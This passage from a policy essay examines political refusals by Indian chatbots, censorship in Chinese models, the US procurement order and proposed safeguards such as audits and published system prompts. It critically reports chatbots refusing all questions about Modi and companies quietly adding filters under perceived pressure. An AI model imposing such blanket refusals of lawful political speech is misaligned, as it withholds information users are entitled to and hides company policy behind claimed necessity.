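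Colville suspects that the ministry's March 2024 advisory on bias and elections influenced Krutrim, since officials had said it was meant for large platforms. That is plausible, and the dispute over Gemini's answer about Modi gave Krutrim another reason for caution. But Colville reports no order to Krutrim, and fear of the government should also have affected Krutrim V2, the company's own model, which answered the press freedom question critically. Krutrim may have just put a crude filter on a Chinese model it had adopted in a hurry. The standard refusal, "I do not have a fully formed response", would fit a filter triggered by names and topics, though Colville thinks the company adapted the model itself.

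The test is too small to estimate a refusal rate, and it covers a product from early 2025. It is good evidence that an Indian company once blocked a whole political subject, but it does little to show that the government made it do so.

### Sarvam-M and the untested newer models

Alok Bishoyi's 2025 test of Sarvam-M forced the model to choose an answer to each of 64 contested questions. Such a test can show which way a model leans when it cannot explain itself or decline. The result may depend on how one person worded the questions and options, and it does not show whether the model would write a speech against the government or a rude verse about a god.

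Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model or BharatGen's latest model. Testers could ask each model the same question about Modi and Rahul Gandhi, and request equally harsh speeches against state governments that buy from Sarvam and against others that do not. If Sarvam's model consistently produced gentler speeches about Sarvam's customers, that would be much better evidence that government business had biased the model than a refusal to discuss Modi would be.

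AI4Bharat, a research lab at IIT Madras, is developing tests of how well models handle Indian situations, such as scams involving Aadhaar details, according to Shaastra's *Marking benchmarks* (2026). That work is useful, but the lab would be a poor choice to audit Sarvam's political answers because it is helping to build Sarvam's models and Sarvam's chief executive, Pratyush Kumar, co-founded the lab.

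Sarvam's sale of Chinese models raises the question of inherited rules again. In November 2026 the company began selling access to DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM models alongside its own through Token Factory, a service that runs on GPUs in India, according to Business Standard's *Explained* (2026). Critics asked why a company with state support for Indian models was promoting Chinese ones. webindia123's *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row* (2026) reports that S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, found no misuse of the subsidy, and that Kumar said Sarvam had bought the service's GPUs privately. Krishnan added that government departments use open-weight models (ones that anybody can download) to keep data in India. Hosting a model locally protects the data but doesn't change the model's training, which is why myShakti repeated Chinese government positions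 while running on an Indian company's servers.

### Influence without an order

Suppose a newspaper prints an answer in which Indus calls the Prime Minister authoritarian while Sarvam is waiting for the ministry to approve more GPUs. Even if nobody in the government complains, a manager who is worried about the approval can add a line to the system prompt that evening and truthfully tell reporters that no official asked for it.

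A police case creates a similar incentive, but the sums here are larger. Sarvam's award is worth about 2.5 billion rupees, so even a one-in-a-million chance of losing it has an expected cost of 2,500 rupees, far more than a typical answer earns. A court can also quash a police case, but a company would struggle to prove that a ministry had refused its next application because of a chatbot's answer.

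Indian newspapers that receive government advertising have faced similar pressure. In June 2019 Reuters reported that Modi's government had stopped advertising in three large newspaper groups, and that people at the papers and in the opposition suspected retaliation for critical coverage. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan argue that AI entrepreneurs need to be able to give the government candid feedback "without fearing adverse consequences". They are writing about industrial policy, but founders who are afraid to criticise a subsidy scheme are also unlikely to let their chatbots insult the minister in charge of it.

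There are good reasons not to assume that this has happened. Private investors put $345 million into Sarvam in 2026 alone, more than ten times its state award (Avik Das, *Sarvam Secures 87% of Indic AI Funding in 2026, Tracxn Reports*, 2026). The technology company HCLTech invested $150 million of that total (CNA, *Indian AI model developer Sarvam raises US$234 million*, 2026), so the government's small stake would give the government few votes. Sarvam's customers also have different political loyalties. When the Tamil Nadu partnership began, an opponent of the BJP governed that state, while the BJP governed Odisha.

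The few test results also do not show a simple link between state funding and avoiding criticism of the government. Krutrim, which was outside the mission's group of model builders, blocked Modi as a subject, while Yotta, which supplied GPUs through the mission, let its chatbot criticise him. Funding gives officials leverage over Sarvam, but there is no documented case of them using it to change an answer.

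BharatGen depends far more on public money than Sarvam does. Its members include several state-run institutes, so a user refused by its model has a much stronger claim under Article 19 than a user refused by one of Sarvam's, even though the government owns a small stake in Sarvam.

### China's binding rules and America's purchasing rules

China requires political loyalty by regulation. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services for the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power. Under a technical standard from February 2024, a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of another set that it should answer. This gives China an official limit on over-refusal, which India lacks. But the limit protects only discussion that the state already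 accepts, because the state's rules determine which questions a model should refuse.

Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu measured the results in *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), using 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused fewer than 3%. The models are now several generations old, but the gap is too large to be chance. Krutrim's DeepSeek refused everything Colville asked it about Modi, though India has no such rule. The two tests used different questions, so their rates are not comparable, but a company can clearly impose severe political refusals without a law requiring them.

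In July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order that tells federal agencies to buy only language models that seek the truth and are ideologically neutral. It describes diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideological dogma. A supplier that loses a contract because it broke the order's terms and did not fix the problem must pay to have the model removed. The order covers only what agencies buy, but a company may find it cheaper to change its model for all customers than to maintain a separate version for the government.

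The American order is easier to contest than an unspoken expectation in India, because its text is public. It could also lead to more openness, because it lets suppliers show their neutrality by disclosing a model's system prompt, specification or test results. Its definition of neutrality is weak, because a president who names one side's ideas as the example of dogma strongly hints to suppliers which answers to change first. An Indian ministry that required "national alignment" in a contract would give a similar hint, and the public might never see the clause.

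### Five safeguards tested on these cases

If Krutrim had published a specification, it would have had to either disclose that its model could not discuss Modi or visibly break its own rules. A published specification would also have helped with Sarvam-M if it had included the instructions that defined bias. But a company can publish good principles and still add a hidden line to the system prompt, so it also has to publish its system prompts and filters, with dated changes. It should also publish any government contract clause about the model's answers.

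A log of legal removals would list each order, the law behind it and the answers it affected. If confidentiality rules allowed the entry, the log would show that an official had ordered a company to suppress a subject, but it would not show that a manager had acted out of fear. Even an empty log can be informative, because a company that refuses every question about the Prime Minister and has logged no orders must explain the refusals as its own policy. The log could be checked against the notices OpenAI has promised users about legal omissions.

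The developer could also agree to treat only court-tested rules as legal grounds for refusing political or religious speech. Krutrim's block would not qualify, since no court has approved anything like it. The rule would also exclude ministry advisories and FIRs. But a developer cannot ignore a valid statute while waiting for a court to rule on it, and section 66A was in force for more than five years before the Supreme Court struck it down. The developer also should not wait for a ruling before blocking sexual images of children. For a disputed offence such as section 152, a workable approach would be to apply the narrowest reading that a court has adopted and name that court. The developer could still refuse for its own reasons, so this safeguard needs to be combined with the rule that company policy must not be presented as law.

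An independent audit is the best protection against pressure that leaves no written record. Colville's use of the original DeepSeek as a control is worth copying. An auditor could run a national model's downloadable weights without a system prompt and put the same questions to the public chatbot. Refusals that only the chatbot makes would point to changes in the product, while comparison with other models would help to reveal slanted training. The auditor should test in several languages and at unannounced times. Neither MeitY nor a lab that helped to build the model should choose the auditor or be able to stop publication.

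A right of appeal would help someone who asked Krutrim who Modi was and got no answer, but it would do little for someone who got a one-sided account and did not know what was missing. India already has committees that hear appeals against social media companies' content decisions, but the central government appoints their members. If such a committee heard complaints about answers on Modi, the government would indirectly be judging criticism of itself, something the Bombay High Court prevented when it struck down the fact-checking unit.

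Together these measures would have exposed Krutrim's block within days. A subtle change of tone in answers about a state customer would be much harder to catch, and of the five measures only an audit has a reasonable chance of finding it.

### Public Constitutional AI

All five safeguards start from existing law or a company's rules. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposes a different source of authority in *Public Constitutional AI* (2024). Abiri credits Anthropic's Constitutional AI with stating a model's principles openly, but objects that the company wrote them and that general principles do not explain individual decisions. Under his proposal, citizens would deliberate on an AI constitution that would guide how developers train models. New bodies called AI courts would apply it to concrete cases, and developers would also use the resulting case law in training.

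For India, the case law is the more attractive part, because it would apply directly to chatbots. An AI court could decide whether a model should write the rally chant about shooting traitors, give reasons, and set a precedent that testers could turn into a rubric. It could also recognise a duty to answer, which Indian speech offences cannot create. And it could hear a complaint about Krutrim's failure to answer questions about Modi without first deciding whether Article 19 binds a private company.

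The legitimacy of a publicly written constitution is less certain. Public drafting is possible on a small scale. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles, and Anthropic trained a model on the result. But a majority can want less freedom than a court would allow. Punjab's elected assembly passed the sacrilege amendment, and Indian voters might well choose to have models refuse all jokes about religion. If they did, Abiri's constitution would protect a satirist less than *Ramji Lal Modi* or *Shreya Singhal*, though its origin would be more democratic.

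An Indian version would therefore need to rank below Article 19, so that the public could require the state's model to answer more requests but could not make it refuse lawful political or religious speech. It would also need independent judges, because judges who owed their posts to the ministry would probably be as lenient with a model it had helped to fund as the review committee has been with blocking orders.
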